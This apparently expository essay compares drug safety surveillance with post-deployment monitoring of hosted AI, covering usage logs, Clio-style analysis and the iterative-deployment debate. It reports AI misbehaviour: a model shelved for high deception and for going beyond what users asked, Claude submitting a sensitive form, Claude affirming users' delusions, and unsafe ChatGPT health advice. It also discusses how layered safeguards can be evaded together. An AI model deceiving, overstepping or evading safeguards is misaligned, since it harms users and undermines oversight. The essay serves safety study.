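# Where monitoring of deployed AI exceeds drug safety surveillance, and where it stops helping

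## How medicines and hosted AI models are watched after release

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval to find, assess and prevent harms. Regulators need it because pre-approval trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is mainly responsible for this monitoring. It collects reports of suspected side effects, looks for patterns in them, and can change a drug's label or press for its removal from the market.

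Companies that release AI models have a similar problem. They test a model before release, and then many people use it for things the tests never covered. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance*, a journal article listed by the business school INSEAD, discusses how to adapt drug-safety methods to AI systems, in healthcare and beyond. But many AI models are hosted, meaning that users reach them over the internet and they run on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. Hosting gives the developer information and a degree of control that drug regulators lack.

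### What trials cannot find

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. For drugs intended for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life, an international guideline sets a minimum of 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them on the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Public documents showed that only 54% of the ordinary long-term medicines met the six-month standard, but they gave no usable figure for more than a third.

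Trials of this size can miss rare reactions. If a reaction affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* trial participants has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reaction that affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,787 people has an 84% chance of including no cases. The chance of seeing no cases falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a trial without any, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,787 people, that upper limit is about 1 in 600.

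Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe a case where the bound is nearly useless. If 6,000 patients each take a drug for six months (3,000 person-years in total) and none has liver failure, the rule of three excludes any rate above 1 per 1,000 person-years. But if the ordinary rate of liver failure is 1 per 100,000 person-years, this excludes only increases of more than a hundredfold.

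Detecting delayed harms takes time as well as large numbers of patients. Trials of Picato, a gel for a skin condition caused by sun damage, included 1,165 people, and the longest exposure that Bouwman and colleagues found on record was three days. The EU approved the gel in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer. Trial participants are also often healthier than ordinary patients, as Colacci and Fralick point out in the *Canadian Journal of Hospital Pharmacy*, so a harm that mainly affects frail people may not show up until doctors start prescribing the drug.

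### One side effect, from patient to signal

The FDA approved the allergy pill cetirizine, sold as Zyrtec, in December 1995 and allowed sales without a prescription from November 2007. Some people who take it daily for months or years itch all over within days of stopping. A short trial is unlikely to detect this, and no trial can if researchers don't follow participants after their last pill.

Complaints about itching after stopping the drug appeared online by 2008. The People's Pharmacy's *FDA Finally Corrects Labeling for Zyrtec and Xyzal Withdrawal Itching* describes a letter printed in a syndicated newspaper column in May 2010, from a reader whose whole body had itched within three days of stopping. The itch went away after the reader took a pill by accident, and the reader had since tried and failed to quit at least ten times.

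For a suspected harm to enter a drug safety database, somebody has to file a spontaneous report, which is an unsolicited report from a patient, clinician or company that a drug may have caused harm. Patients and clinicians can report to the FDA directly or to the manufacturer, which must pass reports on. According to De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, 5% of all reports came directly and 95% came through manufacturers. Both kinds are recorded in the FDA's database under standard medical terms, and neither needs medical confirmation first. The database held more than 14 million reports by August 2017.

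A reviewer then has to search the database for related reports. In *Pruritus after discontinuation of cetirizine*, Chung, La Grenade and Harinstein (2019), all FDA staff, searched under eight terms, from "pruritus" (itching) to "rebound effect", because a report of this reaction might sit under any of them. They excluded patients with an earlier skin disease, whose itch might have been the old illness coming back. That left 146 cases, three of them from medical journals. The median patient had taken the drug for two years and began to itch two days after stopping. Physicians or nurse practitioners had reported only 14 of the cases. The best evidence came from 55 people who had restarted the drug and stopped again. Of these, 54 itched again, and the remaining record gave no outcome.

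A cluster like this is a signal, a possible new link between a drug and a harm that deserves investigation. A Dutch team (Ekhart, van der Horst and van Hunsel, 2016) had already described 12 such patients in *Unbearable Pruritus After Withdrawal of (Levo)cetirizine*. The FDA posted the potential signal in the third quarter of 2017 and then added the reaction to the list of side effects on prescription labels. A prominent warning followed in May 2025, fifteen years after the newspaper letter. By then the FDA (2025) had counted 209 cases reported since April 2017, 87% of them by the people taking the drug.

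The FDA calls the reaction rare because Americans bought about 62.7 million packages over the counter in 2022 alone. The People's Pharmacy, which has heard from hundreds of readers, doubts that it is rare. Neither knows what share of long-term users itch when they stop, and the FDA says it cannot determine the likelihood.

### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that could be used to estimate under-reporting. Each study compared the number of reactions found through intensive data collection with the number reported to the official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies lay between 82% and 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

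The spread in underreporting rates is as much of a problem as the median. 100 reports represent about 560 reactions if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do, so a regulator cannot work out the true number by multiplying its reports by a standard factor.

Even severe, unmistakable drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, nearly always to a drug, in which the outer skin comes away in sheets, and hospitals often treat it in burn units. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's reporting programme received 25 cases between 1995 and 2000. Over the same years, the 14 burn centres that answered the researchers' request admitted 250 cases, and hospital discharge records suggested a total of about 674. The programme therefore received 10% of the number of cases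 counted by the burn centres and 4% of the number estimated from hospital records.

The 4% estimate is less reliable than the 10% estimate. The discharge code also covered two milder conditions, and the researchers assumed that 15.5% of the 4,349 admissions, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis because that was its share among the reports to the programme. If doctors report the deadliest condition more readily than the milder ones, 674 is too high and 4% is too low. The 10% estimate, however, may be too high. When the researchers tried to match individual patients, they found only three possible overlaps between the 25 reports and the 250 burn-unit cases, though missing details made the matching hard.

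*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which physicians' most common reasons for not reporting adverse reactions were that the reaction was already well known (76%), that it was too trivial (71%), and that they were unsure the drug had caused it (66%). The last reason is the most harmful, because the cause of a new side effect is typically uncertain. However, the same survey found that physicians were most likely to report serious, unknown reactions to new drugs. The reports that do arrive often lack detail. In a Brazilian study that Aung and colleagues describe, only 4.4% of 999 reports contained enough information to judge whether the drug had caused the reaction.

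### Finding a pattern without a rate

The FDA receives more than a million reports a year, so reviewers use statistics to decide where to look. The standard tool is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. It needs only four counts. The numbers here are invented:

| | Itching after stopping | All other reactions | Total reports |
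|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 (*a*) | 960 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 (*c*) | 998,000 (*d*) | 1,000,000 |

Itching makes up 4% of the reports on drug X and 0.2% of the reports on all other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 20 (4% divided by 0.2%). Analysts also use the reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, which here is about 21, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 29. A common rule flags a drug-event pair when there are at least three cases and the lower end of that interval is above 1. Itching with drug X easily meets both conditions. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* applies the same rule to a drug for high blood potassium.

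The table's four cells do not count people who took the drug without harm. The 40 reports could come from 50,000 users or from 5 million, a hundredfold difference in risk, and the table would look the same. The ratio can also change when the drug's risk has not. If a lawsuit over an unrelated side effect brought in 9,000 extra reports on drug X, its proportional reporting ratio for itching would drop from 20 to 2. *High‐risks drug adverse events associated with Cetirizine and Loratadine* gives a reporting odds ratio of 15.53 for "withdrawal syndrome" with cetirizine, based on 828 reports. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that cetirizine users are fifteen times as likely to suffer withdrawal. Calculating a rate requires an exposure denominator, the number of people, doses or uses to divide the harms by, which is missing here.

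### Drug surveillance that has a denominator

Regulators supplement spontaneous reports with active surveillance, which means searching systematically for harms without waiting for reports. The simplest form is phoning patients. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, describe a programme that called 246 Peruvian patients on a glaucoma medicine up to three times over 60 days. The calls found about 64 reactions per 10,000 daily doses, while spontaneous reports on the same product, across the countries that sell it, came to 0.004 per 10,000 doses sold. The gap overstates the danger, because every reaction the calls found was mild and most were eye irritation that the product information already listed. The study was also small and run by the manufacturer's own staff. The spontaneous reports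 did cover more kinds of reaction, 36 against 11 from the calls, because they drew on a far larger population.

The FDA's Sentinel System does the same with insurance claims and health records on more than 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, which they run on their own computers, and they return summary tables. For example, the program might identify everyone who started either of two drugs, follow each person until they stop taking it, count hospital admissions for bleeding and add up the time at risk. Dividing admissions by time at risk gives the admission rate.

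This can overturn what the reports suggest. After the blood thinner dabigatran came onto the US market in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding with it than with warfarin, the older standard. FDA staff wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 that Sentinel's pilot version had found lower bleeding rates among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. Doctors had probably been reporting bleeds on the new drug but not on the old one. The Sentinel comparison adjusted little for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older Americans found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

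The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations. Their records show who received which vaccine on which day and what illnesses followed, so researchers can check selected reactions week by week as a new vaccine comes into use. Researchers can also use the records to measure risks that they could not calculate from spontaneous reports, however numerous. They found, for instance, that toddlers given a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine had about one extra fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses, compared with toddlers who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection.

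So drug regulators do have some data on their denominators, but it is incomplete. Sentinel depends on events being recorded in a medical record or an insurance claim, so it misses a packet of cetirizine bought in a supermarket and an itch that nobody takes to a doctor.

### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking cetirizine without itching. The app sends the question to the developer's servers, along with any earlier messages in the conversation and an account identifier. The servers check the account and add the developer's standing instructions for the model.

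In many systems, the text then goes through a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations or actions, for example into harmful and harmless. The classifier should let through a question about allergy pills but might block a request for help with a nerve agent. Text that gets through goes to machines that hold the model, which consists of billions of numbers fixed in training. The model generates its answer a fragment at a time, and another classifier can check the answer as it forms and cut it short. The user sees whatever text was not blocked.

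While handling a request, the servers can write an entry in the usage log, the stored record of what users sent to a model and what it answered or did. A full entry holds the time, the account, the model version, the message, the answer and the classifiers' scores. If the model was working as an agent, running programs or browsing websites, the entry can also hold each action it requested.

The developer controls everything between receiving a message and returning an answer. It decides who can have an account, what standing instructions the model gets, how strict the classifiers are, which version of the model replies and what the log keeps. It can change any of these without touching the user's device. When a cloud partner runs the servers, the two companies divide this control, and the developer may see much less of the traffic. If another business has built a product on the model, the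 developer may see a request without knowing who sent it.

The developer controls neither what users ask nor what they do with the answer. Users may lie about why they are asking. They may follow the answer, ignore it or forward it to a friend, and the log does not show which unless someone comes back and mentions it. A log therefore records use but often misses any injury that follows. Spontaneous reports about medicines have the opposite limitation, since they describe injuries but do not show how many people took the drug.

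Once a pharmacy has sold a packet of pills, the manufacturer cannot alter them, and usually nobody records when the buyer takes one. The developer of a hosted model has four advantages. First, the logs can be complete, with an entry for every use whether or not anybody noticed a harm. Second, the developer can use those logs to measure exposure, meaning how many requests and accounts stand behind a given number of bad outcomes. Third, patching can be fast, because a change on the servers reaches every user with their next message, whereas cetirizine took almost eight years to get from a posted safety signal to a prominent warning. Fourth, the developer can stop serving the model to everyone at once, whereas people may still have a withdrawn drug at home.

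## The argument for releasing AI systems and correcting them in use

A developer that can watch every use of a model and change it within hours has less need to find every fault before release. AI companies use this argument to justify iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps, learning from their use and correcting them before wider release. OpenAI has made the argument in several public statements.

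OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which a company's first experience with a powerful system is also its only chance to make it safe. OpenAI also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred quick cycles of release and correction to planning "in a vacuum".

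OpenAI's early experience gives some support to the argument for correcting AI systems in use. In June 2020 it let outside developers start sending requests to GPT-3, a language model on its servers. About two years later, it reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". It had also found gaps in its existing tests and was building new tests and classifiers to fill them.

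### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI ties the argument to how AI improves. In what it calls a "discontinuous" world, AI jumps from solving toy problems to transforming the world. Today's systems then reveal little about the transformative one, and a developer can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one.

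A developer releases a model and sees it fail in a way that no test covered. The developer then writes a test for that failure, adds a safeguard, and applies both to the next model before release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes going through this cycle with a long-running model that it paused during internal use. The method works if the next model fails in similar ways and the same safeguards still work on it.

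That depends on how much changes between one release and the next, and "continuous" progress can still be very fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* by one of its writers. The response points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, which may be steep. OpenAI itself expects the transformation to start within a few years and the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable.

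Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles smoothly every year. A company that releases a model every month would then improve on its previous model by about 6% each time, while a company that releases one a year would improve by 100%. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description (Nolan, 2025: *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

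### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's example of discontinuous thinking is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of malicious use and gave some news outlets a limited demo. It then released a partial version, and months later the full model, but the wave of misuse it had feared did not follow.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about that release and rejects this account of it. He says OpenAI practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in increments and sharing lessons at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He also objected to what he saw as the post's burden of proof, which would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on their concerns.

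Brundage's complaint suggests that "iterative deployment" refers to two different policies. A company can widen access only when the last step has produced good evidence of safety, or it can keep widening access until evidence of harm appears. These policies lead to different decisions when harms are slow to surface. Under the second policy, access to cetirizine would have kept widening for years, because hardly anyone had connected the itching with stopping the drug.

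### When the lessons stop carrying over

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", provided that developers take proper precautions. His main criticism, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, is that progress includes phase changes, which are steps between models where the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He thinks several OpenAI releases may already have been phase changes, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first reasoning model. He expects the most important ones to come later, and he thinks greater ability may well cause safeguards to fail just as it makes failure more dangerous. In his view, a developer that waits for visible harm before reacting to exponential progress will react too late.

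Mowshowitz also doubts that stacking safeguards helps as much as OpenAI hopes. OpenAI layers its defenses so that all of them must fail before an incident occurs. In a hypothetical example, if four layers each miss one failure in ten, independently of one another, one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. But if whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz thinks high-stakes failures would be more like the second case, because the skills a model needs to evade one safeguard mostly work on the rest. He accepts that layers can still help against misuse and odd, non-malicious failures.

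He thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-2 even though the model proved harmless. Nobody knew that in advance, and a staged release let the company find out while it could still switch the model off. For the same reason, he would let developers move much faster with hosted models than with models whose weights they publish. But he thinks the strategy is sound only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop."

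### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI can answer that it never promised to release everything. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI says that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might limit access to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools the model had developed. Its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars it from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also calls for safeguards during development.

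Events in 2026 tested this reply. In August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on letting safeguards guide the pace of its work. This followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might be unusually good at hacking. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. One new model had changed the precautions OpenAI needed, which is close to what Mowshowitz means by a phase change. But OpenAI had noticed the change by testing the model, and it had a rule for what to do next.

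Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. By stopping this release, OpenAI met Mowshowitz's condition at least once. But the public never used the model, so the evidence against it must have come from inside the company. The decision therefore supports testing before release, and it is little evidence of how well a developer can correct a model afterwards.

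OpenAI has been moving in that direction more generally. On the day it confirmed the decision, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, closely monitored use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI's employees may therefore be the first users to encounter a new fault.

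In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", which fits poorly with progress in small steps. He wants confidence in safety to limit how fast companies scale up their systems, and he believes no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz welcomed the essay but wanted commitments to back it up.

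### Four premises

Without the forecasts about AGI, the case for releasing a particular system and correcting it in use rests on four premises:

1. Its harms show up in use.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. The developer can fix them.
4. What happens before the fix is tolerable.

All four conditions have to hold. They don't require a continuous world, because a developer could find and repair every fault in today's model and still learn nothing about the next one. OpenAI needs continuity for its stronger claim that releasing today's model makes later ones safer.

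Critics mostly dispute the premise about tolerable harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behavior before developers have fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do the same. Medicine is a partial counterexample, since regulators approve drugs knowing that trials can miss rare reactions. But they require those trials first, and the manufacturer cannot decide alone that the remaining risk is acceptable. MIRI's writer raises the extreme case of an experiment that could kill everyone, where uncertainty about the result is a reason not to run it.

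### A simple model of total harm

A short formula shows how much a fast correction is worth:

**Total harm = (uses per day × harm per use × days until corrected) + loss that no correction can undo**

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people use a hosted model a million times a day, and one use in 10,000 causes moderate harm, such as a day's illness after bad advice about a medicine. That makes 100 harms a day, which add up to 500 if the developer corrects the fault five days after release and 109,500 if correction takes three years.

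Harm accumulates from release, including the time before anybody notices the fault. At 100 harms a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for 60 days and then takes five days to repair causes 6,500 harms. Cutting the repair to one day would prevent 400 of them, while noticing the fault after 30 days would prevent 3,000. If a fault is corrected five days after release but the fix removes only 90% of the harm, the remaining ten harms a day add another 10,900 by the end of the third year.

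Scale matters as much as speed. If one product causes harm for five days and another for three years, they do the same damage when the first causes 219 times as many harms a day. A hosted model can reach very many people soon after launch, which can cancel much of the advantage of quick repair.

Now suppose that on the first day somebody uses the model to cause a disaster as bad as a million of the ordinary harms:

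| | Corrected in 5 days | Corrected in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that builds up until correction | 500 | 109,500 |
| Loss that no correction can undo | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1,000,500 | 1,109,500 |

Fast correction still prevents 109,000 ordinary harms, but the million harms from the disaster occur however quickly the developer acts. Fast correction therefore cuts the total by only about 10%, compared with more than 99% without the disaster.

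The 500 ordinary harms are permanent too, since a patch cannot undo a day of illness. They belong in the first part of the formula because their number grows with each day of delay, whereas the disaster happens all at once. Correcting the system quickly can help before a disaster by shortening the period in which one might happen. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 0.05% over five days and 10% over three years. Whether 0.05% is tolerable depends on the size of the disaster.

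Each of the four advantages of hosting supports a different part of this argument. Complete logs support the premise that somebody notices the harm, and noticing it early reduces the days until correction. Measuring exposure gives the developer the uses per day and, with a count of harms, the harm per use, which help it judge whether the harm before a fix is tolerable. Fast patching supports the premise that the developer can fix the fault, and limits the damage done in the meantime. If a fault has no patch yet, the developer can stop serving the model, which reduces uses per day to zero.

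The advantages of AI monitoring over drug safety surveillance do little to support the premise that harms show up in use. If a fault appears only in rare circumstances, or only in a later and more capable model, even a complete log of today's use may not show it.

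## What usage logs record and voluntary reports miss

A spontaneous report exists because somebody suspected a drug and took the trouble to report it. An entry in a usage log exists because somebody used the model. That difference affects almost everything else in the two records:

| | Spontaneous report on a drug | Full log entry for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A patient, clinician or manufacturer | The servers, automatically |
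| What triggers it | Suspicion that the drug caused harm | Any request, harmful or not |
| When | Days to years after the harm | During the exchange |
| The person | Age, sex, illnesses and other medicines, if the reporter fills them in | An account, plus whatever the user mentions |
| The product | Drug name, often with dose and dates | Exact model version |
| What the product did | The reporter's account | The exact answer and any actions the model requested |
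| What happened to the person | The reason for the report, though often short on detail | Usually absent |
| Uses that caused no harm | Absent | Present |

The two records therefore have opposite gaps: drug reports lack the total number of users, and logs usually lack the outcome.

Logs are more informative about harm when the model works as an agent, because the log may contain the harmful act itself. When a model only gives advice, any injury happens outside the log. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, describes its Claude model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

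### A case of bad advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbor was poisoning him. He grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape from the hospital. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading because his blood contained bromide, which was once a common ingredient in remedies for insomnia and anxiety and is toxic in large amounts. His bromide level was about 230 times the top of the normal range.

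As he recovered, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had used sodium bromide from the internet instead of table salt for three months.

If OpenAI still has the conversation, its log could contain:

- the man's exact question, and anything he mentioned about his diet
- the exact answer, with any warning it included
- the date and the model version
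- whatever else he asked from the same account, before and after.

Only the hospital and the patient knew:

- that he had eaten bromide, and for how long
- his bromide level
- his psychosis, his three-week stay and his recovery
- his vitamin deficiencies and just how restrictive his diet was.

The doctors are more careful than Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, which states that the chatbot suggested the swap. They never saw the conversation, and they think any passage about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. They worked out from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and asked 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but cannot establish what he read, because answers vary and depend on the earlier conversation.

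OpenAI had little chance of noticing the harm on its own. A question about replacing chloride looks like chemistry homework. The log would have contained a clue only if the man had come back and mentioned symptoms such as the acne, thirst and unsteadiness he had noticed.

### Replaying, searching and finding unreported harm

Once a developer learns of such a case, it can read the stored exchange and run it again with the same model version, standing instructions and earlier messages. Because models usually pick their words partly at random, one repeat shows little. But if 30 of 100 repeats recommend bromide without a warning, the fault is common, and the developer can use the same test to check a fix. Replaying a conversation harms no one, whereas the nearest equivalent in drug safety is for the patient to take the drug again, as some cetirizine users did, and risk the same reaction.

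The developer can also search old log entries for a problem that nobody knew about at the time. After the bromide case, OpenAI could look for every stored answer that offered bromide as a substitute for salt in food. Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts for a newly discovered problem. The FDA can search its old reports too, as it did for cetirizine, but it will miss any case that nobody reported. A developer can find those cases unless the text is missing, for example because the customer's contract requires zero data retention.

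Logs can also reveal risky answers before anybody complains. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full histories. They used Gemini, a Google model, to rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers in the 15,555 conversations about health. About one conversation in five contained a high-risk answer, and more than half of the users in every country had received at least one. The faults included unsafe doses and failure to send people to a doctor.

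Some of the danger was visible only in light of a user's earlier conversations. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights may suit a healthy adult but harm someone who mentioned an ulcer or an operation weeks earlier. When Gemini also received each user's earlier disclosures, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

These ratings measure risk, so they don't show how many people followed the advice or became ill. One of the researchers read a sample and identified a specific fault in all 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk. That suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers Gemini missed. The volunteers were paid online workers, who may not be typical users.

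### How to summarize a million conversations

Developers receive too many messages for people to read, and many of the messages are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns without having staff read raw conversations. It works in five steps:

1. **Describe each conversation.** A language model answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A question about stopping cetirizine might become "advice on stopping an allergy medicine."
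2. **Group similar descriptions.** Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each description to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. **Name the clusters.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. The cetirizine question might end up under "explain side effects of common medicines."
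4. **Remove private information.** The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private details.
5. **Arrange the results.** The system sorts thousands of clusters into broader categories, which an analyst can browse like a map.

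Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic skips the fourth step and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network whose operators would not have filed a report. Anthropic banned the network.

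Anthropic also used the clusters to find mistakes in its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poor at finding a single extreme case. A few questions about replacing chloride would probably go unnoticed in a large cluster about diet. The results also depend on how an analyst words the question in the first step. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some of the groups' questions worked well on a public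 set of conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text.

### What Claude's conversations revealed

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, or where the user handed it moral judgments or personal decisions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and the researchers clustered descriptions of the worrying ones.

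About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some, Claude confirmed that the user was a prophet or the target of an elaborate surveillance plot. The researchers also found signs that harm had followed. Users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, then expressed regret with phrases like "it wasn't me."

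Those last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the boundary of "severe" is uncertain.

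In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average, so a developer that relied on complaints might have counted them as successes.

People also have no reason to report their own misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them, or about five conversations, included requests that broke the company's election rules.

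### Finding out what happened to the users

Surveys can help fill in the outcomes missing from usage logs. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company matched survey answers to usage data. On Claude's consumer app, active minutes and the number of conversations had almost no relationship to wellbeing. People who used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, scored higher on all four measures.

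A log measures minutes precisely but does not record whether a user opened the app on purpose. The survey is limited too, because it cannot show whether deliberate use improves wellbeing or happier people use AI more deliberately, and because only 28% of the people who answered in March answered again in September.

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The evidence on loneliness is moderate, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments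 if the longer break had no effect. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity. Logs of that use would contain ordinary requests for help with work, and a reviewer could read them all without finding a harmful answer. If AI made these people lonelier, it did so by replacing conversations with other people, which the logs would not record.

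*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments help link usage data to records of incidents and wider social effects. The Vaccine Safety Datalink similarly links vaccination records to later diagnoses, but healthcare organizations already hold both. A chatbot developer and a hospital usually have no shared identifier for the same person, and the person may not want them to have one.

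### What users can add

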